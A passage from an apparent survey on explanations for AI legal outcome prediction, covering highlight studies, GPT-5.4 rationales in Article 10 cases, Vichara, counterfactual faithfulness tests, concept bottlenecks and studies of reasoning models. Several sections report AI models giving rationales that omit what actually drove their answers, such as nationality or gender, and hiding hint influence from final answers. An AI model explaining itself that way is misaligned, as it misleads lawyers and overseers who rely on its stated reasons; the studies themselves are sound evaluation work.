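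The same study raises the concern that readers may trust the system too much. One editor said of it that "even if it got it wrong made me trust it more", because the many shades of blue suggested that it had considered the whole case. An editor also took the absence of dark highlighting as a sign that the case involved no injuries. But the system had attention scores only for the first 4,800 tokens and left everything after that unmarked, so it could not have highlighted an injury described later.

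A larger study, *Effects of XAI on Legal Process* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2023), found that highlights had little effect on where people read. It gave 206 American law students three legal complaints with machine-written summaries, and showed highlights to some of the students. Software recorded which lines were on screen each second. Students with and without highlights divided their time among the parts of each complaint in much the same way. This is weak evidence that highlights don't lead lawyers to read only the coloured parts, but it also suggests that highlights may not direct them to the important ones.

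*Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks* (2019) tested highlights of varying quality on crowd workers who were classifying non-legal texts. Perfect highlights made workers faster on two of three datasets but not more accurate, and bad highlights could lower accuracy. A lawyer who can't tell good highlights from bad would therefore risk making mistakes to save some time.

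### From highlights to legal labels

After the disappointing test, Branting and colleagues turned to SCALE ("semi-supervised case annotation for legal explanations"), a method that labels text with legally meaningful patterns. They applied it to disputes over internet domain names at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO). To win such a dispute, a trademark owner must show that the domain name is identical or confusingly similar to the trademark, that the domain name's holder has no legitimate interest in it, and that the holder registered and used it in bad faith.

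SCALE starts from the part of each decision where the panel gives its findings. People labelled these findings in 25 of 16,024 decisions, and software copied the labels to similar sentences in other decisions. The team then trained a model to recognise the same patterns in the facts and the parties' contentions, which come before the panel decides anything. Another model predicts the outcome from these labels.

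The labels supply the connection that participants had missed. Ferro, Aberdeen and colleagues (2019) developed the annotation scheme for this purpose in *Scalable Methods for Annotating Legal-Decision Corpora*. It has layers for the type of statement, the legal issue and the more specific factor. A plain highlight might mark a sentence comparing a domain name with a trademark, while SCALE can add that the domain name contains the whole trademark, which counts towards confusing similarity. Annotators need to understand the language of the decisions, but they do not have to design a set of legal features from scratch.

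Unlike highlights, labels can also show what is missing. Suppose Teska had never signed a nondisclosure agreement and the model predicted that Orrin would lose. The missing agreement might be the main reason, but Orrin's account would contain no passage about it to highlight. Branting (2020), in *Explanation in Hybrid, Two-Stage Models of Legal Prediction*, argues that people without a lawyer particularly need this kind of explanation, because they can learn from it which further facts would strengthen their claim.

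SCALE may not transfer easily to other courts. WIPO panels use very consistent language in their findings, which makes it easier to copy labels from one decision to another, and Ashley wonders whether the disputes are unusually repetitive too. ECtHR judgments cover far more varied facts. A label that makes sense to a lawyer also may not help her make better decisions. Branting calls the research on what self-represented litigants need from such systems "woefully deficient" and leaves the question of which explanations help them to future work.

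## Written rationales from GPT-5.4 in freedom-of-expression cases

Branting wanted explanations that connect the facts to the legal issues. A large language model can write out such connections under legal headings, without any labelled decisions. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, a University of Copenhagen study, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote some reasons without guidance and organised others around the ECtHR's legal test. Law students gave the organised reasons higher marks, but the predictions made with them were no better.

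### The Article 10 test

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression, including the freedom to receive information. States may restrict it only under certain conditions, which the Court checks in four steps:

1. *Interference.* Did a public authority restrict the applicant's freedom of expression? If not, there is no violation.
2. *Lawfulness.* Did the restriction have a basis in national law, and was that law clear enough for people to foresee how it would apply?
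3. *Legitimate aim.* Did the restriction serve one of the aims in Article 10, such as national security, preventing crime or protecting other people's reputations?
4. *Necessity.* Was the restriction "necessary in a democratic society"? The Court asks whether it met a pressing social need, whether the state gave relevant and sufficient reasons, and whether it was proportionate to its aim.

An interference that fails any of the other three steps violates Article 10. Necessity requires the most judgment, because the Court has to weigh the applicant's freedom against the state's aim. The Court also leaves states some latitude, known as the margin of appreciation.

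### Three prompts

The team collected 30 Article 10 judgments published from April 2025 onwards. For each case, GPT-5.4 received the facts and the relevant national law as they appear in the judgment, about 5,000 words on average. It also received the application numbers of the precedents that the Court cited in its reasoning, a hint that nobody would have in a pending case. The model had to write up to 1,000 words of reasons and then predict whether there was a violation.

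The researchers tried three prompts:

- *No guidance.* The prompt asked for an assessment by the Court's standards, organised step by step, but didn't name the steps.
- *An expert's scheme.* The prompt set out the four steps, with the questions to ask at each one and the prediction that should follow from the answers.
- *A scheme from the official guide.* GPT-5.4 first read the Court's guide to Article 10 and extracted a procedure from it, which a further prompt told it to apply. This procedure combined lawfulness and legitimate aim, and added details such as the narrower latitude that states have over political speech.

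The last instruction in the expert's scheme is backwards as printed in the paper. It tells the model to predict a violation if the interference *was* necessary and no violation if it was not. This may be only a misprint. If GPT-5.4 was given this wording, it did not follow it in at least one case, where it found a restriction unnecessary but predicted a violation.

A four-step scheme in a prompt affects how the model organises its answer, but nothing forces the model to derive its prediction from those steps. GPT-5.4 wrote its reasons before its prediction, unlike the models given the Indian prompts that asked for a 1 or a 0 first. But before writing anything visible, it produced hidden reasoning that averaged between about 1,700 and 3,600 tokens, depending on the prompt. It may have settled on the outcome there, and OpenAI does not release that text. Checking whether the visible reasons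 are faithful therefore requires a separate test, such as changing a fact and rerunning the model.

### Higher marks, similar predictions

Three senior law students marked answers for 22 of the cases. They saw the facts, the Court's own reasoning and the answers to two of the three prompts side by side. They recorded whether each of the four steps was present and rated how comprehensive it was compared with the Court's version, from 1 to 5, with 0 for a missing step. Three language models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) applied the same marking scheme, under a prompt that described the answers as law students' work.

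| Prompt | Steps present (students) | Comprehensiveness (students) | Comprehensiveness (models) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 96% | 3.95 | 3.61 | 0.82 |
| Expert's scheme | 100% | 4.45 | 4.13 | 0.77 |
| Scheme from the guide | 99% | 4.22 | 4.00 | 0.77 |
| Always answering "violation" | – | – | – | 0.77 |

All three students and all three models ranked the prompts in the same order. The expert's prompt gave GPT-5.4 the same headings that the markers used to score its answers, which makes the result less impressive. Missing steps also lowered the average for the unguided answers, about a tenth of which left out lawfulness. The unguided answers would average about 4.1 if only the steps present were counted, so omissions explain roughly a third of the gap between 3.95 and 4.45. The rest may reflect better legal analysis or just a closer fit to the marking scheme.

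The high share of steps in the unguided answers may also explain why the scheme did not improve the predictions. GPT-5.4 could already apply the Article 10 test without the expert's prompt, which mainly made it apply the steps more consistently. The students found that the answers departed furthest from the Court's reasoning on necessity, where a heading does little to help the model weigh a prisoner's studies against the workload of prison staff.

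The researchers describe the answers as complete in structure but shallow in substance. They found thin analysis of proportionality, vague conclusions where the Court is firm, too much reliance on what national courts had said, and a tendency to predict violations. GPT-5.4 also cited about 21 paragraphs of the facts per case, while the Court cited 13. But it never invented a paragraph number, so a lawyer can check its references, and it cited 81–86% of the paragraphs in its input that the Court had relied on.

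### What 22 cases can show about accuracy

GPT-5.4 predicted 18 of the 22 outcomes correctly without guidance (0.82) and 17 with either scheme (0.77), a difference of one case. Seventeen correct answers are compatible with a true accuracy between about 55% and 92%. Reliably detecting a five-point difference between two prompts would probably take several hundred cases.

The Court found a violation in 17 of the cases, so only five could test whether the model recognises a justified restriction. The model also got 17 cases right, the same score as always answering "violation". The researchers conclude that its accuracy reflects the more common outcome and not the legal test. This is possible, but the model could also have reached 17 by missing a few violations and recognising the same number of justified restrictions.

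The students' marks were also almost unrelated to whether a prediction was correct. Answers with correct predictions averaged 4.27 for comprehensiveness and those with wrong predictions averaged 4.20, and the correlation was 0.08. With 60 independent answers, the true correlation could still be as high as about 0.33, and the uncertainty is greater here because the 60 answers come from only 22 cases. The results therefore show that an answer can get high marks even when its prediction is wrong, but they don't rule out that better reasoning makes a correct prediction more likely.

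GPT-5.4 may also have seen some of the judgments during training, since its training data runs to the end of August 2025 and the Court had published roughly half of them by then. Newer models have since come out, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was released in April 2026, before the study was finished. They may reason better about necessity, but testing this would require more cases, especially ones the state won.

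### A prisoner's internet printouts

Such answers are hard to mark, as in one of the cases that GPT-5.4 got wrong. The applicant was in a Turkish prison after being convicted of belonging to a terrorist organisation. His wife sent him 61 pages of internet printouts, which he said contained physiotherapy exercises and material for a course in real-estate management. The prison withheld them without assessing their content.

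In the European Court of Human Rights' *Tergek v. Türkiye* (2025), the majority found no violation. It reasoned that checking large numbers of printouts could overwhelm prison staff, that outside messages might be hidden among them, and that prisoners had other ways to get publications. It also deferred to the Turkish Constitutional Court, which had considered the issue in an earlier case, *Diyadin Akdemir*.

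GPT-5.4 predicted a violation under all three prompts, mainly because the prison had rejected a whole category of documents without examining the ones in question. The answers under the unguided prompt and the expert's scheme each scored only 2 out of 5 for necessity. The researchers suggest that the model lacked the Court's tacit understanding of what makes a prison workable.

However, the model's input included the workload argument. Paragraph 23 of the facts quotes the Constitutional Court's view, in *Diyadin Akdemir*, that inspecting photocopies would place an unreasonable burden on prisons and courts. None of GPT-5.4's three answers cites this paragraph. All three criticise the Constitutional Court for dismissing the complaint with a brief reference to its earlier case law, but none discusses the reasoning in that earlier case.

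All three answers also misuse *Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom*, a case about political advertising. They cite it to support the claim that prisons must assess documents individually or give individual reasons for withholding them. The Court cited it for nearly the opposite point, that a general rule can be more practical than examining every case separately. The citation would probably reassure a reader who didn't look up the application number.

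A lawyer could find both faults by following the references, which is an advantage over the broken fragments that Expert B had to judge. She could then argue that the prediction gives too little weight to the burden on prisons. She still would not know whether the model had failed to use paragraph 23 in making the prediction or had only left it out of the reasons.

#### Was the prediction wrong?

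The majority's view is disputed, and the vote was 4–3, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Blanket Bans behind Bars* (2025). According to Ní Chinnéide's *Procedural and substantive deference* (2025), the three dissenting judges doubted whether the ban was lawful, because the national legislation did not mention printouts or allow prisons to withhold documents solely for their format. They also objected that the ban applied to all prisoners and all printouts, whatever their content. Ní Chinnéide finds the dissent convincing. GPT-5.4's objections were similar in substance but less precise about the law.

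The outcome may also change. A panel referred the case to the Grand Chamber, a formation of 17 judges, in September 2025 (European Court of Human Rights, *Referral of Tergek v. Türkiye to the Grand Chamber*, 2025), and it was still pending in June 2026 (European Court of Human Rights, *Cases pending before the Grand Chamber*). If the Grand Chamber finds a violation, GPT-5.4 will have been right under every prompt, as will the rule that always answers "violation".

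Some of the differences also come from information missing from the model's input. The majority accepted that the ban was lawful because the parties had not disputed it, but the input left out the parties' submissions. Much of each answer concerns another letter, from the applicant's sister, which had reached him a year late. The input also omitted that the Court had declared the complaint about this letter inadmissible because the Turkish courts had already put the matter right. The Copenhagen team's students marked comprehensiveness against the majority's judgment, although the team has good reason to value sound reasoning above agreement with the Court.

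### How far to trust the marks

The students usually gave similar marks. On comprehensiveness, their marks were within one point 87% of the time. But most marks were 4 or 5, so this would happen often even if they were marking carelessly. When the researchers corrected for chance, agreement was 0.09 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

The three language models agreed with one another more than the students did (0.41 against 0.09), but their marks correlated only weakly with the students' average, at between 0.16 and 0.33. The researchers conclude that the models are consistent but not a valid substitute for people. That may be right, and the models in the study of ECtHR highlights showed a similar pattern, but the students' average is itself unreliable. If 0.09 is a fair measure of how reliable one student's marks are, even a perfect judge would be expected to correlate with the average of three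 students at only about 0.5. The low correlations are therefore partly due to noise in the students' marks. Even if those marks were perfectly reliable, comparing the models' marks with them would measure plausibility, not faithfulness.

### Decision points in Indian appeals

A developer can impose more structure by dividing the work among several calls to a model. Nair and Anish (2026), in *Vichara*, do this for Indian appeals. Their system, named after a Sanskrit word for deliberation, works as follows:

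1. A classifier labels each sentence by its role, such as fact, argument, precedent or ruling.
2. A language model uses the facts to summarise who is appealing, against whom and what they want.
3. The model extracts *decision points* from the document. Each one records an issue, who decided it and the outcome, with the reasons and the date if the document gives them.
4. The system keeps only the decision points of the court hearing the appeal. From these and the court's final statement, the model writes a summary of the ruling.
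5. The model compares this summary with what the appellant wanted and answers "granted" or "dismissed".
6. It writes an explanation under five headings: facts, legal issues, applicable law, reasoning and conclusion.

In the published example, the state of Maharashtra wants to charge sales tax on standing timber. The court had dismissed the state's appeal in 1969, but agreed to a review because nobody had mentioned that the legislature had retrospectively changed the definition of "goods". One decision point records the new definition, and another records that the timber counts as goods because the contract required it to be cut. The system outputs "granted".

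The headings make the explanation easy to follow, but it is hardly a prediction, because the text given to the system already states that the timber was "goods" and that its sale qualified as a sale of goods. The explanation still says that the court "is expected to rule" that the tax applies. The system is generally given the court's reasoning and told to treat the final statement in it as the most authoritative evidence of the result. With OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, it was 82% accurate on 3,044 appeals, but this mainly measures how well it extracts a decision the court has already made.

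*NyayaRAG* (Nigam, Patnaik and colleagues, 2025) suggests how much harder a forecast would be. It tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on Indian Supreme Court cases. The model predicted the outcome correctly 51% of the time from the facts alone and 62% from a summary of the whole judgment. Legal experts also rated its explanations higher when it had the judgment, at 5.2 out of 10 compared with 4.5. The same model reached 77% accuracy in Vichara, although on different cases.

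Vichara's structure constrains its prediction more than a list of steps in a prompt would. The model call that predicts "granted" or "dismissed" receives only the summaries of the case and the ruling, so an error in either can change the prediction. But the ruling summary draws on both the court's final statement and the decision points, and a reader can't tell which of them determined it. The explanation is a post-hoc rationale, because the model writes it last and receives the predicted outcome in its instructions.

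### What the advocates rated

Three practising advocates, each with seven or eight years' experience, rated 25 explanations from each of four language models. They saw the court document, the prediction and the explanation, and scored each explanation from 1 to 5 for *clarity*, *linking* (how well it connects the facts to the predicted outcome) and *usefulness* to a legal professional. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.63 to 0.70, much higher than the students'.

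| Model in Vichara | Accuracy on 3,044 appeals | Clarity | Linking | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 82% | 4.57 | 4.96 | 4.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% | 3.43 | 3.77 | 3.29 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72% | 3.44 | 3.29 | 3.33 |
| Mistral 7B | 69% | 4.11 | 4.44 | 3.85 |

Mistral had the lowest accuracy, but its explanations had the second-best ratings on every measure. A lawyer who chose Mistral over Llama for its better-rated explanations would get the less accurate system. Four models are too few to support a general rule, but this result is a reason not to treat a well-written explanation as a sign of a reliable prediction.

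Nair and Anish also tested the system without decision points. Accuracy with GPT-4o mini fell from 80% to 72% on a smaller set of 56 appeals, a difference of about five cases, and the linking score fell from 4.96 to 4.10. The ratings may not be comparable, because this test used 15 explanations, while the full system's scores are identical to those from the earlier 25.

The linking score is the easiest to mistake for a measure of faithfulness. The advocates judged whether the explanation supported the system's predicted outcome, so a persuasive argument for a wrong prediction could earn a 5. GPT-4o mini scored close to the maximum even though about one in five of its predictions was wrong. The guidelines also asked how well an explanation would help a practitioner understand "the reasoning behind the AI's decision". The advocates had the court's reasoning and could compare the explanation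 with it, but they could not check the explanation against the model's reasoning.

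## Checking a written rationale by changing one fact

Someone with access to Vichara could have tested its explanations by editing the facts of a case and running the system again. This kind of test doesn't require access to a model's activations, so it also works on closed models. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) proposed checking whether such models behave consistently with their own explanations. They found that faithfulness varied with the model, the task and the type of explanation.

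In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified for a nursing job. Over 100 runs, it chose the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations cited skills and traits in 85% of the runs, age in 62% and gender in none. When the researchers swapped only the applicants' genders, the model chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time, and its explanations still never mentioned gender.

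### How the test works

The full method has four steps:

1. A second language model lists the concepts in the question, such as the applicants' ages, and plausible alternative values for each.
2. The same model rewrites the question so that one concept changes, or disappears, and everything else stays the same.
3. The model under test answers the original and every rewritten version 50 times, with an explanation each time.
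4. The researchers compare how far each change moved the answers with how often the explanations had cited that concept.

For step 4, Matton and colleagues define a concept's *causal effect* as the average distance between the model's answers to the rewritten questions and its answers to the original:

CE(x, C) = average over new values c′ of D(answers to x with c′ ‖ answers to x)

The distance *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another:

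D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · ln(P(y) / Q(y)), summed over the possible answers *y*

It is 0 when the change makes no difference, and has no upper limit. The *explanation-implied effect* (EE) is the share of explanations that present the concept as having influenced the answer. Faithfulness on a question is the correlation between the two across all its concepts:

F(x) = correlation of CE(x, C) with EE(x, C)

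A score near 1 means the explanations mostly cite the concepts that matter and leave out the others. A negative score means they tend to cite the wrong ones.

Fifty answers give only a rough estimate of a probability, so Matton and colleagues fit one statistical model to all the questions together, assuming that concepts of the same type, such as gender and race, have effects of similar size.

### A wage claim that took nine years

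Suppose a Georgian builder sued his Austrian employer for unpaid wages, the Austrian courts took nine years, and he has complained to the ECtHR about the delay. A closed model predicts "violation" in 80 of 100 runs. Its usual rationale is that nine years is far too long for a simple wage claim. The builder's lawyer changes one fact at a time and runs the model 100 times on each version.

| Change to the facts | "Violation" afterwards | Causal effect | Original rationales citing the concept |
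|---|---|---|---|
| Nine years become two | 70% | 0.03 | 96% |
| Georgian becomes Austrian | 40% | 0.38 | 0% |
| Six adjourned hearings become one | 75% | 0.01 | 60% |
| A claim for €9,000 becomes €12,000 | 79% | 0.00 | 5% |

The causal effect of nationality, for example, is:

0.4 · ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.2) ≈ 0.38

The faithfulness score is −0.53. With 100 runs of each version, the ten-point fall after shortening the delay could be due to chance, but the forty-point fall after changing the nationality is too large for that. Nationality has no bearing on how long a court may take to decide a wage claim. The model might have learned to use nationality from earlier judgments, if applicants of some nationalities had mostly brought cases against states that often lose.

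The lawyer now has a reason to distrust the 80% that she could not have found by reading the rationale.

### Results on social bias and medicine

Matton and colleagues used 30 questions from a social bias benchmark, most of them deliberately ambiguous, and 30 from medical licensing exams. They did not test legal predictions. The table shows average faithfulness with 90% credible intervals, the ranges that probably contain the true values.

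| Model | Social-bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42–1.00) | 0.50 (0.18–0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24–0.86) | 0.34 (0.05–0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28–0.91) | 0.30 (0.01–0.59) |

The oldest and weakest model has the highest score on both sets, but the intervals overlap so much that the ranking is uncertain. All three models date from 2024 or earlier. In five of the social-bias questions, the text settled the answer, for instance by stating who had stayed in the car. Every model scored 0.95 on these questions, so the method can produce high scores when explanations deserve them.

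One of the ambiguous questions is who was trying to buy drugs, a Black man fidgeting with his pockets or a White woman asking about prices. GPT-4o usually answered that it could not tell, and its explanations never mentioned race or gender. With both removed from the question, it chose the person asking about prices 95% of the time, up from 8%. Matton and colleagues infer that the mention of social identity had triggered the model's safety training. A legal prediction tool might become similarly cautious whenever a case file mentions ethnicity, while its explanation cites thin evidence.

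Rationales can also omit legitimate reasons. One medical question concerned a young woman with anorexia who had collapsed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended cognitive-behavioural therapy, and its explanations always cited her blood pressure and pulse, which had a causal effect of 0.07. They never mentioned that she was alert and oriented, which had the largest effect, 0.32. Removing that fact changed the model's preferred answer to in-patient psychiatric care. An alert patient may well need hospital care less, but a doctor who relied on the explanation would have checked how the model used her blood pressure and pulse, not her alertness.

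The overall score is less useful than these individual comparisons. GPT-3.5 scored 0.84 on a question about which of two office workers was productive, even though its explanations never mentioned the second-largest influence on its answer, which was that one of them used a wheelchair. GPT-4o scored 0.80 on the same question even though no concept had an effect above 0.03. A correlation depends on the pattern of the effects, not their size, so it can be high even when every effect is small. In the wage claim, the row for nationality would be far more useful to the lawyer than the overall score of −0.53.

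### Rewrites that change too much or too little

The test requires each rewrite to change only one thing. GPT-4o did the rewriting, and it sometimes made mistakes. In the question about drugs, it had listed race as a concept but also swapped the two people's genders. Matton and colleagues noticed this and renamed the concept. In another case, GPT-4o removed a patient's gender but left "he" and "his" in the text. Matton and colleagues checked 50 rewrites of social-bias questions and 50 of medical questions, and found errors in 6% and 10% of them, respectively.

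Judgments are much longer than exam questions, so errors would probably be more common. Changing "Georgian" to "Austrian" in the builder's case may leave a Georgian name, a birthplace in Tbilisi and an interpreter at the hearing. If the model still infers that he is Georgian, the test will understate the effect of nationality. If the rewrite also removes the interpreter, the test will combine the effect of nationality with that of the interpreter, whose presence can matter to a fair trial.

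The same problem makes it hard to prove that a *cited* reason was irrelevant. Deleting the statement that the patient was anorexic hardly affected any model's answers, most likely because the text still described her refusing meals and insisting that she was fat. Similarly, if the builder's case file lists hearings from 2011 to 2020, the model can infer the delay even if the summary is changed. The lawyer would have to change the dates, the adjournments and the stated length together. If the share of "violation" answers then fell to 30%, the rationale would have been right about the delay but would still have left out nationality. A large effect from a concept the rationale omits is therefore stronger evidence against the rationale than a small effect from one it cites.

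The test can also give misleading results when concepts interact. Teska promised secrecy, so deleting Orrin's disclosure from the boat-paint dispute might leave the prediction unchanged. A rationale that discussed the disclosure would then look unfaithful even if the model had weighed it correctly. Testing combinations, as with the masked phrases in the criminal cases, would reveal the interaction but take many more runs. Even with one change at a time, the medical experiment took 17,200 responses per model, or about 570 per question.

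A concept's apparent importance also depends on the value that replaces the original. Cutting the delay from nine years to eight would have made the delay seem almost irrelevant. For the medical questions, Matton and colleagues only removed concepts, because they could not judge which changes to a clinical measurement were meaningful. A lawyer could choose legally meaningful values, such as a delay that the ECtHR has accepted in similar cases.

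She should also add to the list of concepts, because the test can only measure the influence of something that someone has thought to change. In these experiments, GPT-4o compiled the list, wrote the new versions, interpreted the explanations and was one of the models tested. Matton and colleagues found that every concept they checked referred to something real in the question, but a list of facts will not include a judge's habit of writing "failed to" about the losing side.

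### Inferring reasons from many decisions

Another approach is to work out what a model tends to rely on from many past decisions. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had eight configurations of small models choose between pairs of invented options. One task was to choose between two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. The model also had to name the attribute that mattered most.

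From the choices on 400 such problems, they estimated a weight *β* for each attribute:

log-odds of choosing A = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄

Here *d* is how many levels better option A is than option B on an attribute. If safety has a weight of 1.5 and A is two levels safer, safety adds 3 to the log-odds of choosing A. The attribute that contributes most to a choice is the inferred reason for it. Because the researchers built every option from the same four attributes, they did not need a language model to find the concepts.

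On 100 new problems in each of three subject areas, this formula predicted 80.4% of the models' choices, but the attribute it inferred as the main reason matched the one the model named only 61.0% of the time. Some mismatches are harmless, because the model could name only one attribute and two may have mattered almost equally. Among the quarter of choices with the clearest leading attribute, the inferred and named attributes differed 11% of the time.

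Freedman and Toni removed one attribute at a time in 314 cases where the reason a model named differed from the one inferred from its past behaviour. Removing the inferred reason changed the choice in 59% of cases, and removing the named reason changed it in 36%. Some of these changes are probably random, since the models did not always repeat a choice even on the same problem. The gap still suggests that past behaviour was the better guide, although the named attribute was often a lesser influence on the choice.

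They interpret the results as "superficial belief", meaning that the models act as if they had stable priorities but report them only partly. A legal version could code cases as factors and add nationality as another variable. It would need hundreds of predictions from the same system, which a regulator or a large law firm could collect more easily than one applicant.

### Do reasoning models disclose what influenced them?

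Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, so they have more room to disclose an influence. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open models on 498 multiple-choice questions from general and scientific exams. Each model answered every question once without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. One hint attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, and another attributed it to the model's own choice in an earlier conversation. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the suggested answer, which happened 10,276 times.

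According to another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it was not consistently higher for larger models. Acknowledgment was most common when the hint was an answer supposedly obtained by unauthorised access (79.4%) and least common when it was the model's own supposed earlier answer (35.5%).

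The percentages depend heavily on what counts as disclosure. Claude Sonnet 4 classified the reasoning as relying on the hint in 53.9% of the cases involving the professor. A second procedure, which first searched for phrases such as "the professor believes", counted disclosure in 97.3%. A legal rationale may likewise mention the builder's nationality when it summarises the facts without presenting it as a reason. Young's explicit hints may also have made disclosure more likely. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed them 74.8% of the time, compared with 39% in a 2025 study with subtler hints. But some answers may have changed by chance, leaving nothing to disclose.

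Legal users often see only the final answer. Using a rougher keyword search, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. The prompt asked the models only to select an option, so many final answers may have been too short to mention the hint, though Young describes the gap as systematic suppression. The gap is still a reason for caution about systems like GPT-5.4, whose chain of thought OpenAI does not release.

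### Advocates and the order of argument

A legal prediction can also change with how the parties present their arguments. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) extends a study first released in April 2026. It uses 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the judges had disagreed. Four language models wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side, and 20 configurations of models, partly overlapping with these four, decided the cases. Each judge model received one argument for each party, always written by different models.

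Because each advocate argued for either side at random, the merits of the cases should not have favoured any of them. Suttle and Lillis measure persuadability as the distance from an even split:

p = |wins of advocate 1 − wins of advocate 2| / 2n

Here *n* is the number of contests between the two. Every judge model was persuadable to some extent. On average, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 70% of the time, depending on the judge. Its win rate was sometimes about 90% in contests between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o, usually the most unequal pair.

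The judges' reasons could still be faithful. A better advocate may make a better legal point, which the judge model can then cite, and courts are supposed to respond to good arguments. Something besides the quality of the arguments also seems to have mattered. Two law graduates who compared the arguments both rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the models did, but neither rated GPT-4o lowest. Because the two agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs, their ratings are a weak standard for judging the models.

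Changes with no legal content, such as where an argument appears, are more revealing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its initial decision in 11% of trials when Suttle and Lillis gave it an opposing argument in a fresh prompt, and in 55% when they gave the argument as a reply in the same conversation. A lawyer who argues with a chatbot about its prediction could easily mistake the effect of replying in the same conversation for the strength of her argument.

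Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the outcome in 11% to 58% of trials. Some of these changes are random. Without any arguments, one configuration of Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer 89% of the time, so two identical runs could disagree up to 20% of the time. Reversing the order changed 11% of its decisions, which is no evidence that order mattered. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its larger reasoning allowance, gave its usual answer 97% of the time, so two identical runs could disagree about 6% of the time. Reversing the order changed 18% of its decisions. The comparison is imperfect because adding arguments may make a model less consistent.

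Suttle and Lillis did not examine whether the judges' written reasons mentioned the order or the conversation, but they noticed that the party a model named on its last line sometimes contradicted the reasoning above it. A lawyer can run the order test on a closed system without rewriting any facts, but she should repeat each version several times. If the result consistently changes with the order, a rationale that cites only the facts and the law omits part of what decided the case.

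## Models that must predict through named concepts

Editing facts and rerunning a model can expose an influence missing from its rationale, but only if someone thinks to edit the right fact. A concept bottleneck model is designed to prevent such influences. It estimates a fixed list of named concepts from the input, then computes its prediction from those estimates alone. If the applicant's nationality is not on the list, it should not be able to affect the prediction.

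Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived this older idea for modern neural networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. They worked with images, but the design also applies to text.

### From facts to concepts to outcome

The model has two parts. The first, *g*, turns the input *x* into concept estimates, and the second, *f*, turns those estimates into the prediction:

ŷ = f(g(x))

In Koh and colleagues' medical task, *x* is an x-ray of a knee, the concepts are ten findings such as bone spurs, and ŷ is the severity of arthritis. In legal outcome prediction, *g* could be a language model that reads the facts, and *f* could be a weighted sum.

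Suppose a bottleneck for trade-secret disputes has three concepts, each 1 if present and 0 if absent:

score = 1.2 × nondisclosure agreement + 0.8 × security measures − 1.5 × reverse-engineerable

Given the boat-paint dispute, the model marks all three as present. The score is 1.2 + 0.8 − 1.5 = 0.5, which the formula 1/(1 + e^−score) turns into a 62% chance that Orrin wins. Orrin's lawyer knows that nobody could work out the curing process from a tin of the paint, because the process leaves no trace in the finished product, so she changes the third entry to "absent". The score rises to 2.0 and the chance to 88%.

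Koh and colleagues call such a correction an *intervention*. It avoids the side effects of rewriting a case file. The 88% is only what the model predicts once its entry is corrected, which a lawyer might mistake for an estimate of how much evidence on reverse engineering would sway a court.

The lawyer can correct the entries, but she may also disagree with the formula. A weighted sum gives each concept the same effect in every case. If the model had a fourth concept for disclosure in negotiations, with a weight of −1, Orrin would lose a point for showing Teska the process, even though Teska had promised to keep it secret. A small neural network or a set of rules could account for the promise, but a network would be harder to read. The list of concepts can also be too short. This one has no entry for identical products, so the model cannot use the best evidence that Teska used the process.

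### Three ways of training

Developers need training cases labelled with both the concepts and the outcome. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using them:

- *Independent* training teaches *g* to reproduce the concept labels and, separately, teaches *f* to predict outcomes from the true labels. The two parts meet only when the model is in use.
- *Sequential* training teaches *g* first and then trains *f* on *g*'s estimates. This lets *f* learn to discount a concept that *g* often gets wrong.
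- *Joint* training adjusts both parts together to minimise the outcome error plus λ times the concept error. With a small λ, the model can sacrifice accurate concepts for better predictions.

The table compares these models with an ordinary network that has no concepts. The arthritis task has four severity grades, and the bird task has 200 species and 112 concepts, such as wing colour.

| Training | Typical error in arthritis grade | Birds misidentified |
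|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| No concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not make predictions worse on the x-rays, but it lowered accuracy on the birds by two to seven percentage points. The x-ray task suited the bottleneck because radiologists use the same findings when they assign the grade. Judges use legal factors in a similar way, but they are not limited to a fixed list.

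### Legal systems that predict from factors

Legal researchers had split prediction into the same two steps years earlier. Issue-Based Prediction, which Stefanie Brüninghaus developed with Ashley, applies a fixed model of the trade-secret claim to a case's factors. As Bench-Capon describes it, the model contains five issues: whether the information was valuable, whether the owner tried to keep it secret, whether there was a confidential relationship, whether the defendant used the information, and whether the defendant used improper means. The program decides which side the factors favour on each issue and combines the answers. A weak factor, which raises its side's chance of winning by less than 20% over the usual rate, is not enough by itself to raise an issue.

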